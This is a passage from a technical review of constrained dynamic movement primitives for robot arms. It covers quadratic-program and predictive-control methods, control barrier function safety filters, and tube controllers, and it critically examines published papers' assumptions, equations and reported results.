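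Cardoso and colleagues simulated a six-joint arm hitting a ball with a tennis racket, which has to be moving when it meets the ball. When they changed the desired final position and velocity, a primitive designed for hitting exceeded one joint's limit of 2 rad, but the quadratic program kept the joint within it. With limits imposed at 1,000 instants, solving the program took tenths of a second. They suggested using via-points to avoid obstacles but did not test this with an obstacle.

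Using acceleration makes the method sensitive to noise. Differentiation can turn an error of 0.01 rad in a recording sampled every millisecond into an error of 10 rad/s in velocity and 10,000 rad/s² in acceleration. Cardoso and colleagues had to smooth the recording before the program could produce a useful imitation.

The Thessaloniki group compared this program with its own and got similar motions, both within the limits. The group's stored weights can produce a motion to a new goal without another optimisation, but the new goal rescales the motion, so keeping it within the limits may require solving the program again.

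### Solving again in every control cycle

For targets that move and obstacles that appear during the motion, the group's online version solves a smaller program every 2 ms:

1. The software uses the current goal and duration to calculate ten nominal points, one for the next control cycle and nine more at intervals of 100 ms.
2. The solver fits a separate sum of Gaussians to these points, subject to the limits. This sum must continue smoothly from the current position, velocity and acceleration, and must also meet the desired final state.
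3. The robot carries out only the first point, and the process repeats.

This cycle is a form of model predictive control. The ten points cover the next 0.9 s, which gives the arm time to brake. At 0.3 m/s, with accelerations limited to 0.4 m/s², stopping takes 0.75 s and 11 cm. A plan that covers only 0.1 s extends 3 cm and can keep the arm moving towards a limit long after it should have started braking.

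The group also places soft limits inside the hard ones. The motion may exceed a soft limit by an amount r, but this adds a penalty proportional to r², and the motion may never cross the hard limit. In the simulations, the gaps between soft and hard limits were 2 cm, 0.1 m/s and 0.5 m/s². The penalty factor for position was 100,000, so the penalty for exceeding the soft limit by 1 cm is 100 times the penalty for being 10 cm away from all ten nominal points. The arm therefore normally stays within the soft limits and uses the remaining space only when it can hardly avoid doing so.

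To save time, the software sets a Gaussian to zero wherever its value falls below 10⁻⁶. This puts many zeros in the solver's matrices, which reduced the average running time for a typical problem from nearly 3 ms to about 1 ms on a desktop computer. Because these times are averages, a robot that relies on a new solution every 2 ms also needs a bound on the slowest solve, or a safe action to take when a solution is late.

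In an experiment on a physical robot, a UR5e handed a bottle to a person whose hand was moving. A camera tracked a printed marker on the hand, and the controller shortened the motion's duration as the gripper approached, then lengthened it within 25 cm of the hand to slow the arm down. Small jumps in the camera's measurements made the unconstrained primitive exceed its acceleration limit, but the quadratic program kept the motion within the soft limits.

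### Replacing an ellipsoid with planes

The space outside an obstacle is not convex, so the program cannot contain it directly. The group encloses each obstacle in an ellipsoid and replaces the ellipsoid with a plane at each predicted point p that comes near it. With centre c and a matrix Σ that describes its shape, the ellipsoid's surface is

(x − c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − c) = 1

The software first computes the left-hand side at p. If the value is below 1.1, it finds the point q where the ray from c through p crosses the surface:

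q = c + (p − c)/√((p − c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(p − c))

The plane that touches the ellipsoid at q has the normal n = Σ⁻¹(q − c), and the program requires

nᵀ(x − q) ≥ 0

at that instant. This is linear in the weights. Since no part of an ellipsoid lies beyond its tangent plane, every position that satisfies the condition is clear of the obstacle.

The plane also rules out a lot of free space. For example, if a ball has a radius of 10 cm and the predicted point is 3 cm to the left of its centre and 4 cm above it, the surface point q is 6 cm to the left and 8 cm up. A position 11 cm directly to the left of the centre is 1 cm clear of the ball, but it lies on the forbidden side of the plane, as does everything on the far side of the ball. The program therefore avoids the obstacle on whichever side the prediction falls, even if the other way round is shorter or is the only one open. If the prediction passes exactly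 through the centre, q is undefined.

For the same ball, the threshold of 1.1 activates a plane only within 5 mm of the surface. A predicted point further out has no plane in that cycle, so the new weights could move it into the ball. The next cycle would add a plane, but by then the arm has less room to turn. From a steady speed, an acceleration of 0.4 m/s² changes the position by only 2 mm in 100 ms, compared with 16 cm in 0.9 s. The obstacle planes have no soft version, so a box that appears just in front of the arm can leave the program without a solution.

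The group tested the planes in a simulation with two ellipsoids. The motion avoided both, briefly exceeding the soft limits but never the hard ones. The main experiment with obstacles on the real UR5e used via-points instead. The arm carried a cube to a bin, and four via-points guided it over one obstacle. Three more made the arm push aside another obstacle that appeared during the motion. The researchers had placed these points by hand relative to markers on the obstacles. A video shows further experiments on dynamic obstacle avoidance, but the article gives no measurements for them.

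Via-points give a weaker assurance than planes. They fix the position at a few instants and leave the path between them unconstrained, so someone still has to check that the whole path clears the obstacle.

### Comparisons with repulsive forces and predictive control

The group also simulated a primitive with repulsive forces that kept it away from its position and speed limits. Its path was very similar to the one from the quadratic program, but its accelerations far exceeded the hard limits. The forces acted only within 3 cm of a position limit, and stopping from 0.3 m/s in 3 cm requires a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². Weaker forces or a wider zone would reduce the peaks but move the path further from the nominal one.

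Another comparison applied standard predictive control to the primitive's differential equations, with the same ten-step horizon as the group's program. The table combines this comparison with the group's tests of its own settings. Some of the tests used different motions and limits, so the failure times cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Spacing of points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive control | 10 ms | no solution at 0.8 s |
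| Standard predictive control | 100 ms | noisy accelerations, no solution at 4.3 s |
| Group's program | 10 ms | no solution at 2.5 s |
| Group's program, hard limits only | 100 ms | no solution at 0.84 s |
| Group's program, soft and hard limits | 100 ms | completed the motion |

In the failure at 0.8 s, the arm reached a position limit while still moving towards it. Longer steps avoided this, but standard predictive control then estimated the acceleration from velocities 100 ms apart, which is inaccurate. The Gaussian formula gives the exact acceleration however far apart the points are.

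The comparison favours the group's method by giving it soft limits, which the standard controller, as the group describes it, lacks. The group's own program also failed without them. A fairer test would give both methods the same soft limits and integrate the primitive exactly over each step, which is possible because the primitive's equations are linear.

### What the limits guarantee

Both versions impose their limits only at sampled instants, so the motion can exceed them in between. The group argues that sampling is enough because the Gaussians are continuous, but continuity alone does not limit the overshoot. If the position is within its limit at two instants δ apart and the acceleration between them never exceeds A, the position can overshoot the limit by at most Aδ²/8. For a ten-second motion with 200 samples and A = 0.4 m/s², that is about 0.13 mm. The acceleration limit also holds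 only at the samples, so an engineer should evaluate the finished motion on a finer grid and tighten the limits if necessary.

In the online version, the robot moves to a newly constrained point every 2 ms. At 0.3 m/s, these points are 0.6 mm apart, so by the earlier argument about gaps between samples, a margin of 0.3 mm is enough. The points further ahead are 3 cm apart, so a thin post can fall between them. As the points move forward, the constraint for the post can repeatedly enter and leave the program, which may leave the arm too little time to avoid the post.

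A more serious gap is that the group does not prove that a solvable step is always followed by another solvable step. The tests support the use of a longer horizon and soft limits to make failure less likely, but these measures cannot rule it out. One standard remedy is to require every plan to end with the arm at rest in a safe position. Then, if the solver fails, the robot can follow the rest of its last plan to a stop, provided that the obstacles stay still and the whole plan satisfies the limits, including between samples. The published program does not impose this condition on its short plans, so it needs a separate emergency stop.

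### Later work

In 2022, Sidiropoulos and Doulgeri replaced the scaling of the primitive with a fast update of its weights. Each update removes the effect of the old goal and via-points and adds that of the new ones, while keeping the acceleration as close as possible to the demonstration. On the real robot, this took less than 0.8 ms per cycle. The update alone enforces no limits, so they also used its output as the nominal motion for the online program. In simulation, this combination kept the demonstrated shape. Classical scaling produced a nominal motion so fast that the program had to hold it at the speed and acceleration limits, which distorted the shape. The researchers still supplied the via-points around obstacles.

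Others have applied similar programs to kernelized movement primitives, which learn an average motion and its spread from several demonstrations. *EKMP* (Huang, 2021) extended this approach to nonlinear hard constraints and to obstacle avoidance for the robot's links as well as its hand. Nonlinear constraints can describe obstacles more accurately, but in general they bring back the risk of inferior local solutions.

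Trombin, Mihailovic and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gait Generation for Multi-Terrain Exoskeletons via Constrained Kernelized Movement Primitives*, use a quadratic program to plan the steps of a walking exoskeleton. The program keeps the foot closest to the average of the demonstrations where they agreed. Linear limits at each sampled point prevent the knee from overextending, keep the foot above the ground, and keep the toes and heel clear of obstacles that a depth camera measures. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on a commercial exoskeleton.

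As with the tangent planes, each limit depends on a prediction of where the foot will be. On stairs, for example, the minimum height rises when the reference foot passes the edge of the step. If the adapted foot gets there earlier, the minimum is still low and the foot could hit the step. The software also blends two constrained paths, one built around the start and one around the end. The blending weights can differ by direction, so the blended path can cross a sloping boundary that neither of the two crosses.

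The Thessaloniki group's program constrains only the end-effector, and the group named the rest of the arm as future work. *Learning by Demonstration with Dynamic Movement Primitives* (Koutras, 2025), a December 2025 talk from the same laboratory, presents whole-arm avoidance that uses a coupling term instead of the quadratic program. The method covers the arm with capsules, combines their distances from moving obstacles into one number, and turns the joints in the direction that increases it. The commanded speed grows without limit as that number approaches zero, so the method, unlike the quadratic program, has no built-in bound on speed or acceleration.

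## Correcting each step by projection onto the safe commands

A safety filter makes the smallest change to the current command that satisfies the barrier condition. It needs only the robot's current state, the nominal command and h, so it can run in every control cycle and respond at once when an obstacle moves. But it does not plan ahead, so the arm can get stuck or brake too late.

### The smallest safe correction

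Suppose first that the robot accepts velocity commands and that h is the signed distance. For a commanded velocity w, the barrier condition is ∇h·w ≥ −γh. At any one position, h and ∇h are fixed, so the permitted velocities are those on one side of a plane in velocity space. The filter leaves permitted nominal velocities unchanged and projects any other onto the plane, replacing it with the closest point there. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) call the result the "nearest safe action".

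For example, suppose a gripper is 5 cm from a wall, moving at 30 cm/s towards it and 20 cm/s along it. With γ = 2 per second, it may approach the wall at no more than 10 cm/s. The filter cuts its speed towards the wall from 30 cm/s to 10 cm/s and leaves its speed along the wall at 20 cm/s.

A primitive produces accelerations, so the free input u enters as an extra acceleration:

ẍ = a_nom + u, where a_nom = [K(g − x) − Dv − K(g − x₀)s + Kf(s)]/τ²

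The safety condition then has the form nᵀu ≥ b, where n and b depend on the current state but not on u. The smallest u that satisfies it is

u = max(b, 0) · n/‖n‖²

If b ≤ 0, no push is needed. Otherwise, since nᵀu is at most ‖n‖‖u‖, u must have length at least b/‖n‖, and only a push in the direction of n is that short. Unlike a repulsive force, this push is zero while the nominal motion is safe, and the inequality sets its size.

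With several obstacles, the filter minimises ‖u‖² subject to nⱼᵀu ≥ bⱼ for every obstacle j. This is a quadratic program with only three unknowns for a motion in space. If one already knows which inequalities hold with equality at the solution, there is a formula here too:

u = Nᵀ(NNᵀ)⁻¹b

The rows of N are the vectors n of those inequalities, and b lists their right-hand sides. Saveriano and Lee use such a formula for velocities, and in their simulations they include exactly the constraints that the unfiltered motion would violate. In a sharp corner, the resulting push can violate a constraint that was left out. Suppose one wall requires u₁ ≥ 1 and another requires −0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ ≥ −0.2. Without a push, the motion violates only the first condition. The smallest push that satisfies the first condition is (1, 0), but it drives the gripper too fast towards the second wall. The quadratic program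 finds (1, 0.5), which satisfies both. The walls in this example meet at 53°. With two walls, the problem arises only when they meet at less than 90°.

### A position constraint and an acceleration command

When h depends only on position, its rate of change ḣ = ∇h·ẋ contains the velocity but not u. The filter therefore can't change ḣ immediately and has to act through the second derivative, ḧ.

Define ψ = ḣ + γ₁h. The ordinary barrier condition is ψ ≥ 0. To keep ψ from becoming negative, apply the same kind of condition to ψ itself, ψ̇ ≥ −γ₂ψ. Substituting the definition gives

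ḧ + (γ₁ + γ₂)ḣ + γ₁γ₂h ≥ 0

The invariance proof now works twice. If ψ starts at zero or above, it stays there, and then h does too. The motion must therefore start with

h(0) ≥ 0 and ḣ(0) ≥ −γ₁h(0)

Differentiating ḣ once more gives ḧ = ∇h·ẍ + ẋᵀHẋ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of h. The filter formula therefore applies with n = ∇h and

b = −∇h·a_nom − ẋᵀHẋ − (γ₁ + γ₂)ḣ − γ₁γ₂h

The term with H accounts for the obstacle's curvature. It is positive when a gripper passes a ball, because the ball's surface curves away from the gripper's path, so less push is needed. The term also requires h to have second derivatives, which the minimum of several distances lacks at its kinks. Yamaguchi and colleagues obtain a smooth h by solving Poisson's equation over the free space, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface. Steering complicates the problem for wheeled robots, because the turning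 rate is also missing from the first derivative of a position-only h (*Safety-Critical Stabilization of Force-Controlled Nonholonomic Mobile Robots*, 2024).

The starting condition is easy to overlook. A gripper that starts 10 cm from a wall at 1 m/s, with γ₁ = γ₂ = 5 per second, has ψ = −0.5 m/s. If the filter enforces the second-order condition with equality from then on, the distance is

h(t) = (0.1 − 0.5t)e^(−5t)

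The gripper reaches the wall after 0.2 s and goes 1.35 cm into it, although the second-order condition holds throughout. A primitive can enter such a state mid-motion. If the gripper is 10 cm from the wall and approaching at 0.3 m/s, suddenly halving τ doubles its speed to 0.6 m/s, above the 0.5 m/s that the starting condition permits at that distance.

### A wall 10 cm away

Now let the same gripper approach the wall at 0.5 m/s from 0.10 m away, with no nominal acceleration. The starting condition holds exactly, because 5 × 0.10 = 0.5. The second-order condition requires

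ḧ ≥ 10 × 0.5 − 25 × 0.10 = 2.5 m/s²

away from the wall. If the arm can deliver this, the distance shrinks as 0.1e^(−5t) and the gripper never touches the wall.

If the arm can decelerate at no more than 1 m/s², it needs 0.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.125 m to stop. It has only 0.10 m, so it hits the wall at 0.22 m/s whatever the filter commands, even though h was positive and the starting condition held.

An arm that has been under the filter from the start would not normally reach this state. When it approaches at a steady 0.5 m/s, it begins to brake 20 cm from the wall, and its deceleration peaks at 0.92 m/s², which is within its limits. The danger arises when a box appears at close range or the nominal motion speeds up near the wall.

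### Choosing h with the brakes in mind

One remedy is to lower the gains. If γ₁ = γ₂ = γ and the starting condition holds, the deceleration required in front of a flat wall is at most γ times the approach speed. An arm with an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and a speed limit of 0.5 m/s can therefore use γ = 2. However, this restricts its approach speed to 20 cm/s when it is 10 cm from the wall, although it could stop safely from 45 cm/s.

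The braking-distance function from the discussion of safe sets wastes less speed. With d the distance to the wall, w the approach speed and A the braking limit, it is

h = d − w²/(2A)

In the wall example, h equals 0.10 − 0.125 = −0.025 m, which correctly places the gripper outside the safe set. Because h depends on speed, u appears in its first derivative and the ordinary barrier condition is enough. That condition requires a deceleration of at least A(1 − γh/w), which never exceeds A while h is zero or more. The filter can therefore always find a command that the arm can carry out, provided the wall is flat and the limit applies to braking straight away from it.

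Most robots and scenes have no such simple formula. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (Freire and Nicotra, 2025) builds h from a family of backup policies, each of which brings the system to a chosen resting state. A simple example is braking fully in front of a wall. This h measures how close the system would come to breaking a constraint, including limits on the input, if it followed the backup policy from now on.

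Including velocity in h is not sufficient by itself. Trotti and Meli (2026), in *Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Predictive Control*, combine the clearance from a round obstacle with the direction of travel:

h = c₁(d − R) + c₂(cos φ − cos θ)

Here d is the distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, and R is the sum of their radii. The angle θ lies between the relative velocity and the direction to the obstacle, φ is the largest such angle that leads to a collision, and c₁ and c₂ are weights. When the robot heads straight at the obstacle, no acceleration can change ḣ, because cos θ has zero slope at θ = 0 and the coefficient of u in Trotti and Meli's formula is therefore zero. This contradicts their argument that u always appears in the first derivative because θ depends on velocity. The function also has the same value at 0.1 m/s and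 1 m/s, apart from a tiny numerical constant, so it does not include the braking distance.

Their controller plans several steps ahead, and in simulations and hardware tests it slowed heavy robots in time to avoid collisions. When the actuators cannot meet the barrier condition, the controller allows a heavily penalised violation and takes the "least unsafe" action. Their safety theorem applies only while that violation is zero.

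Sometimes no command satisfies all of a filter's constraints. In *DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a filter with command limits, for a walking robot among several moving obstacles, had a solution in 99.6% of cases during training. This was a harsh test, because the robot carried out the unfiltered commands and so reached states that a working filter might have avoided. But at a 0.4% failure rate, a controller running at 500 Hz would have no solution twice a second on average, so any such filter needs a defined action for these cases.

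### A filter on the primitive itself

Vesentini, Meli and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Movement Primitives With Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Trajectory Planning*, bring the filter and the primitive together. They write the primitive in control-affine form, meaning that the input enters linearly while everything else may depend on the state in any way. In the notation used here, this is

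ẋ = v/τ

v̇ = τ(a_nom + u)

ṡ = −αs/τ

The learned weights in a_nom never change. Vesentini and colleagues compute u from a closed-form expression, avoiding the iterative optimisation that earlier constrained primitives required. A new obstacle changes h, and the next control cycle uses the new h without solving for the whole motion again.

They tested the method in simulation and on a real mobile robot with three limits: a maximum speed, clearance from obstacles and a maximum centrifugal acceleration, which keeps the wheels from slipping in curves. These limits constrain u in quite different ways. One way to write them is:

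| Limit | Function | Where u first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of at most V | h = V² − ‖ẋ‖² | in ḣ |
| Clearance from an obstacle | h = d(x) | in ḧ |
| Centrifugal acceleration of at most A_c | h = A_c − (size of the sideways part of ẍ) | in h itself |

The centrifugal limit needs no barrier condition, because it restricts the acceleration directly. However, it also limits how sharply the robot can turn to avoid an obstacle. At 1 m/s, a limit of 2 m/s² means a turning radius of at least 0.5 m. A robot heading for a wide wall 0.3 m away at that speed cannot turn in time and has to brake.

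When two or three constraints are active at once, the single-constraint formula no longer gives the smallest safe correction. The engineer has to merge the constraints into a single smooth function h, check the possible combinations of active constraints, or solve the small quadratic program.

A planar mobile robot is also an easier case than an arm because it has no elbow that could hit something while the controlled point stays clear.

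### Does the robot still reach the goal?

For some obstacles, the filter derived above does not preserve the primitive's guarantee of reaching the goal, although Vesentini and colleagues state that the barrier functions preserve it.

Once the phase has faded, the only nominal acceleration on a robot at rest is the spring's pull, K(g − x)/τ². The robot stays at rest if u cancels this pull. Since u points along ∇h, directly away from the obstacle, this can happen only if the goal lies directly behind the obstacle's surface. With ḣ and ḧ zero and the filter active, the second-order condition reduces to γ₁γ₂h = 0, so the robot can get stuck only at the edge of the safe set, with no clearance beyond any margin already included in h. By contrast, the repulsive force in the earlier example left the arm stuck 5 cm in front of the obstacle.

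This can happen when the start, the centre of a ball and the goal lie on one line and the primitive moves along it. The nominal acceleration and ∇h both lie along the line, so u does too. The gripper brakes and creeps towards the ball without ever leaving the line, even though the goal is in the safe set and the way around the ball is open.

As with a repulsive force, a slight disturbance frees a gripper stuck in front of a ball but not one stuck in front of the flat side of a box. With K = 150, τ = 1 s, a ball of radius 10 cm and the goal 20 cm behind its centre, a sideways slip at the surface grows exponentially at a rate of about 9 per second, so a slip of 0.1 mm becomes about 1 cm in half a second.

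Many different starting points can lead to the same point in front of the box, so this deadlock is not rare and noise would not cure it. A proof that the robot reaches its goal needs an assumption that excludes flat and gently curved surfaces.

A convex safe set bounded by planes is enough to preserve convergence to the goal, and Saveriano and Lee rely on convexity when they argue that their filter does so. At a planar limit, the straight line to any goal in the safe set runs along the plane or away from it, so the spring cannot press the robot against the plane. The same argument covers corners where several planes meet. The claim is less secure for their general learned systems, because a curved motion can run straight into a plane on its way to a goal on the permitted side. A primitive loses that curvature as its forcing term fades.

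An obstacle in the middle of the workspace makes the safe set non-convex, so something other than the filter has to supply the detour. An engineer can use a learned detour or re-optimised weights as the nominal motion and let the filter correct any remaining unsafe commands. Yamaguchi and colleagues put a planner before the filter. The planner optimises a short sequence of velocity commands under a barrier condition at every step, and the filter then corrects the current command in real time. They tested this on four-legged and humanoid robots, and describe single-step filters as myopic because the safest small change now can conflict with the task later. A longer plan can get the robot around more obstacles, but any finite plan can still be too short to reach past a wide box.

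### Slowing the phase while the filter acts

Even a brief intervention can spoil the rest of the motion. The phase s depends only on time, so it keeps falling while the filter holds the arm back. Suppose α = 4 and τ = 1 s, and a person's hand blocks the arm from 0.4 s to 0.9 s, while s falls from 0.20 to 0.03. By the time the hand withdraws, the phase has passed the Gaussians that shape the middle of the motion, and the arm heads almost straight for the goal. If it was supposed to lift a cup over the rim of a tray, it may drag the cup across the rim instead.

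Slowing the phase when the arm lags behind the plan, as Saveriano and colleagues describe, doesn't help here, because the filter changes the plan itself and the arm follows the changed plan closely. A simple alternative is to use the size of the correction:

τṡ = −αs/(1 + c‖u‖)

With c = 4 s²/m and a steady correction of 2.5 m/s², the phase runs at one eleventh of its normal rate. Over the same half-second, s falls only from 0.20 to 0.17, so most of the shape is still to come when the hand moves away.

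The safety proof still holds after this change because the second-order condition depends on the current value of s, through a_nom, but not on its rate of change. The forcing term still fades as long as u stays bounded, though more slowly.

Slowing the phase can make matters worse when the obstacle doesn't move. The spring pulls the arm towards a moving anchor, and on a blocked path that anchor passes through the box. At the normal rate, the anchor soon comes out on the other side and may pull the arm around the edge. At one eleventh of that rate, a 0.3 s passage takes 3.3 s, and the arm spends that time against the front of the box. An engineer can limit how long the phase stays slow, or slow it only for people and other things likely to move away.

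Pupa, Di Vittorio and Secchi (2025), in *A Novel DMPs Based Approach to Comply ISO/TS 15066*, solve an optimisation problem to adapt primitives so that they comply with speed and separation monitoring. In this safety mode for collaborative robots, the distance the robot must keep from a person depends on how fast they approach each other.

### A filter around several demonstrations

A filter can also keep a robot close to what people have shown it. Davoodi, Iqbal and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Robot Trajectory Control Using Probabilistic Movement Primitives and Control Barrier Functions*, learn the average μ of several demonstrations for each joint and their standard deviation σ at each instant. They then require the joint angle q to stay within one standard deviation of the average, which gives two barrier functions per joint:

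h₁ = σ + (q − μ) and h₂ = σ − (q − μ)

The controller works as follows:

1. An inner control law uses a model of the arm to cancel its inertia, gravity and other forces. Each joint error e = q − μ then obeys ë = u, where u is a free input for that joint.
2. A tracking condition asks the error to shrink at a set rate, but allows a shortfall δ.
3. Two barrier conditions keep the error between −σ and σ, with no shortfall allowed.
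4. In every cycle, a small quadratic program for each joint minimises u² plus a penalty on δ².

The joint therefore follows the average more closely where people varied the motion less. Davoodi and colleagues tested the controller on a two-link robot and a six-joint arm, including experiments on a UR5e, and it ran in real time. The controller acts on the motors as well as the planned motion, so its guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the arm. They also assume that every joint starts within its limits.

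Here, too, the input first appears in the second derivative. Davoodi and colleagues handle this with a reciprocal barrier function B, which is small far from the limit and becomes infinite at it, and they require Ḃ ≤ γB. B then stays finite, so the joint never reaches its limit, but it may come very close. For a joint that starts at rest with h = 0.16 rad and γ = 1 per second, the clearance guaranteed after two seconds is less than a millionth of a radian, compared with 0.02 rad under the condition ḣ ≥ −γh.

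The limits are also tighter than the demonstrations. For a normal distribution, about 68% of the demonstrations lie within one standard deviation of the average at any instant. If six joints varied independently, all six would be within their limits only about 10% of the time. Staying near the average still does not protect the robot from a new box, because the box can stand inside the permitted band. A related paper, *Rule-Based Safe Probabilistic Movement Primitive Control via Control Barrier Functions*, therefore studies two ways to modify the probabilistic primitive around obstacles. It divides the task into simpler subtasks and uses a finite-state machine, a set of rules for switching between them.

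### A learned filter for a seven-joint arm

For an arm with seven joints, it is hard to write down an h that accounts for obstacles, speed and motor limits together. In *HJ-SafeDMP*, Ramesh and Prakash (2026) learn such a function and use it to filter the output of a primitive. They start from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which assigns to each state the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if the robot responds as well as possible under the worst possible disturbances. For the gripper in front of the wall, with no disturbances, this value is −2.5 cm, the same as the braking-distance function gives.

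The classical method computes these values on a grid. For a seven-joint arm, the grid has 14 dimensions, one for each joint angle and joint speed, so 50 points per dimension would require about 6 × 10²³ points in total. Ramesh and Prakash instead train the value function on recorded demonstrations, without a model of the robot. Their training objective avoids evaluating actions unlike those in the data. A closed-form rule then corrects the primitive's output. On a seven-joint arm, this correction ran orders of magnitude faster than filters that solve an optimisation problem at each step.

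The rule is fast because the quadratic program has the closed-form solution given at the start of this section, not because h is learned. That solution applies to a learned or hand-written h, provided there is a single barrier condition and no separate limits on u. *SafeDMPs*, which Prakash also co-authored, likewise criticises real-time optimisation as computationally demanding, and replaces the filter with a tube around the motion. This criticism is strongest when there are many obstacles, or when limits on the command must hold at the same time.

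The guarantee is probabilistic, despite the words "provably safe" in the paper's title. Ramesh and Prakash calibrate the learned function by conformal prediction, which compares its predictions with a set of held-out cases and adds enough margin to cover a chosen share of them. On average, this margin covers the same share of new cases, provided they come from the same source as the calibration cases. Covering 99.9% of new cases requires at least 999 calibration cases. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar arrangements of obstacles.

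## Keeping the motion inside a tube around the learned path

A tube is a set of time-varying upper and lower bounds around the nominal motion. To keep the robot between them, the controller adds a correction that grows without limit as the robot nears a bound. A formula gives this correction directly, so the controller does not have to solve an optimisation problem at each step. Most of the published mathematics is about keeping the robot inside the tube, but the robot will still hit an obstacle if the tube runs through it.

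### Joint limits through a change of coordinates

The simplest tube has fixed walls. In 2018, Duan, Camoriano and colleagues, in *Constrained DMPs for Feasible Skill Learning on Humanoid Robots*, kept joints within their limits by running the primitive on a new variable ξ instead of the joint angle q:

q = (q_max + q_min)/2 + tanh(ξ) · (q_max − q_min)/2

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so q stays within its limits for any value of ξ. For a joint that can turn 60° either way, a goal of 54° corresponds to ξ = 1.47. If the primitive overshoots and ξ reaches 3, the joint only reaches 59.7°.

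When Duan and colleagues raised the goal of a demonstrated motion, the plain primitive peaked at 48.5°, past the 35° limit, while theirs peaked at 34.4°. Their method also suits trial-and-error learning, which adds random noise to the weights, because it keeps every trial motion within the limits. A simulated iCub humanoid first dropped a ball into a cup after about 12 trials, and its torso stayed in the permitted range.

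However, the new coordinates compress the motion near the joint limits. At 54°, a small change in ξ turns the joint only 19% as far as it would in the middle of the range, and a goal exactly on the limit would need an infinite ξ. Joint limits also don't keep the arm away from obstacles, so Duan and colleagues still used a repulsive force for that. The force moved the upper arm from 1.4 cm inside a board to 1.0 cm clear of it, but the hand ended about 1 cm from its goal.

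### A barrier around a reference path

Lu, Wang and Yang (2021), in *A constrained DMPs framework for robot skills learning and generalization*, let the walls follow a path. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that becomes infinite at the edge of the permitted region. If z is the deviation from a reference path and b is the largest permitted deviation, its simplest form is

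V = ½ ln(b²/(b² − z²))

They derive an extra acceleration for the primitive that makes V fall. V therefore stays finite, and z can't reach b.

The reference path itself has to avoid the obstacles. Lu and colleagues tried two ways of building a path around a new block on a 20 cm by 16 cm map. Interpolation gave a usable path, but extending the learned primitives gave one that ran through obstacles already on the map. They also planned a two-handed motion with a 33 cm box. The distance between the hands varied from 32 to 33 cm with the constraint and from 31 to 37 cm with the plain primitive.

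### The correction in SafeDMPs

In *SafeDMPs* (March 2026), Tiwari, Nath and Prakash put a tube around the motion of a primitive. They take the correction from Das, Basu and Jagtap (2024), in *Spatiotemporal Tubes for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks in Unknown Systems*, who designed it for machines whose equations of motion are unknown. Each coordinate has its own pair of bounds, so at any instant the tube is a box. In every control cycle, the software does the following:

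1. The primitive computes the next nominal position.
2. If this position is too close to a spherical obstacle of radius r, the software moves it straight outwards until it is r + δ/2 from the centre, where δ is the width of the tube. The result, x_safe, is the centre of the tube.
3. For each coordinate, the software computes the normalised error e = (x − x_safe)/(δ/2), which is 0 at the centre of the tube and ±1 at the walls.
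4. It computes the correction u = −[4κ/(δ(1 − e²))] · ln((1 + e)/(1 − e)), where κ is the gain.
5. It sends the arm to the nominal position plus uΔt, where Δt is the length of the cycle.
6. If the arm is far from the nominal motion, it increases τ, which slows the primitive down.

The correction is the negative gradient of the potential ½κ[ln((1 + e)/(1 − e))]², which is infinite at the tube walls. The tube is thus a kind of repulsive field that surrounds the path instead of the obstacle.

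One equation in the paper multiplies by (1 − e²) where it should divide. The table compares the two versions for a tube 10 cm wide and κ = 1 cm²/s.

| Distance from the wall | e | Correction when dividing | Correction when multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 0.5 | 5.9 mm/s | 3.3 mm/s |
| 5 mm | 0.9 | 62 mm/s | 2.2 mm/s |
| 0.5 mm | 0.99 | 1.06 m/s | 0.4 mm/s |
| 0.05 mm | 0.999 | 15 m/s | 0.06 mm/s |

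Multiplying makes the correction shrink to zero at the tube wall, so it could not keep the robot inside. The algorithm in the same paper divides instead, as Das, Basu and Jagtap do, so the equation is probably a misprint.

The 2024 formula can fail when there are several coordinates, because it divides by 1 minus the sum of all their squared errors. If three coordinates are each 60% of the way to a wall, the sum is 1.08 and the divisor is negative, so the correction pushes the robot outwards. The algorithm in *SafeDMPs* avoids this by dividing each coordinate by its own 1 − e².

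### Simulated and real tests

The researchers turned curves from a handwriting dataset into three-dimensional motions and simulated them on a Panda arm at 200 Hz. They compared their method with a primitive that had a repulsive force and with a neural motion model with barrier constraints. The neural model solves an optimisation problem at every step.

| Measure | Neural model with barriers | Primitive with repulsive force | *SafeDMPs* |
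|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time per step | 321 ms | 0.67 ms | 0.10 ms |
| The same, with compiled code | 1.8 ms | 0.23 ms | 0.037 ms |
| Mean error, undisturbed | 22.4 cm | 2.3 cm | 1.1 cm |
| Mean error with sudden pushes | 39.2 cm | 2.3 cm | 5.3 cm |
| Time to recover from a push | 1.29 s | 0.41 s | 0.025 s |
| Extra time per obstacle | 0.41 s | omitted because of collisions | 0.63 s |

The tube controller is about 3,100 times faster than the neural model, but only about 49 times faster when the code is compiled. The compiled neural model would fit into the simulation's 5 ms cycle, but not into the 1 ms cycle used on the real arm.

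The other differences are harder to interpret. The neural model's 22 cm error occurred without obstacles, so it mostly reflects how well the model learned the motion rather than how its safety layer performs. A fairer comparison would apply a closed-form barrier filter, which could also be very fast, to the same primitive.

The primitive with the repulsive force deviated less than half as much as *SafeDMPs* under sudden pushes but took longer to recover. Without obstacles, the repulsive force should be zero, so both primitives should reproduce the demonstration equally well. But one had twice the error of the other, so their settings or controllers probably differed too. The paper cites Hoffmann and colleagues for the repulsive-force baseline and reports that it got stuck in local minima. Their steering term, though, provably cannot stop the arm short of the goal among stationary obstacles,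 so the test may have used a different force.

Two claims in the text don't match the table. The text says *SafeDMPs* converges 35% faster around obstacles, but in the table the neural model is 35% faster, at 0.41 s against 0.63 s. The text also says *SafeDMPs* uses 65% less memory, but that figure compares uncompiled *SafeDMPs* with the compiled neural model. When both are compiled, *SafeDMPs* uses 48% less.

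*SafeDMPs* showed no oscillation or local minimum in 100 trials. If the trials were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

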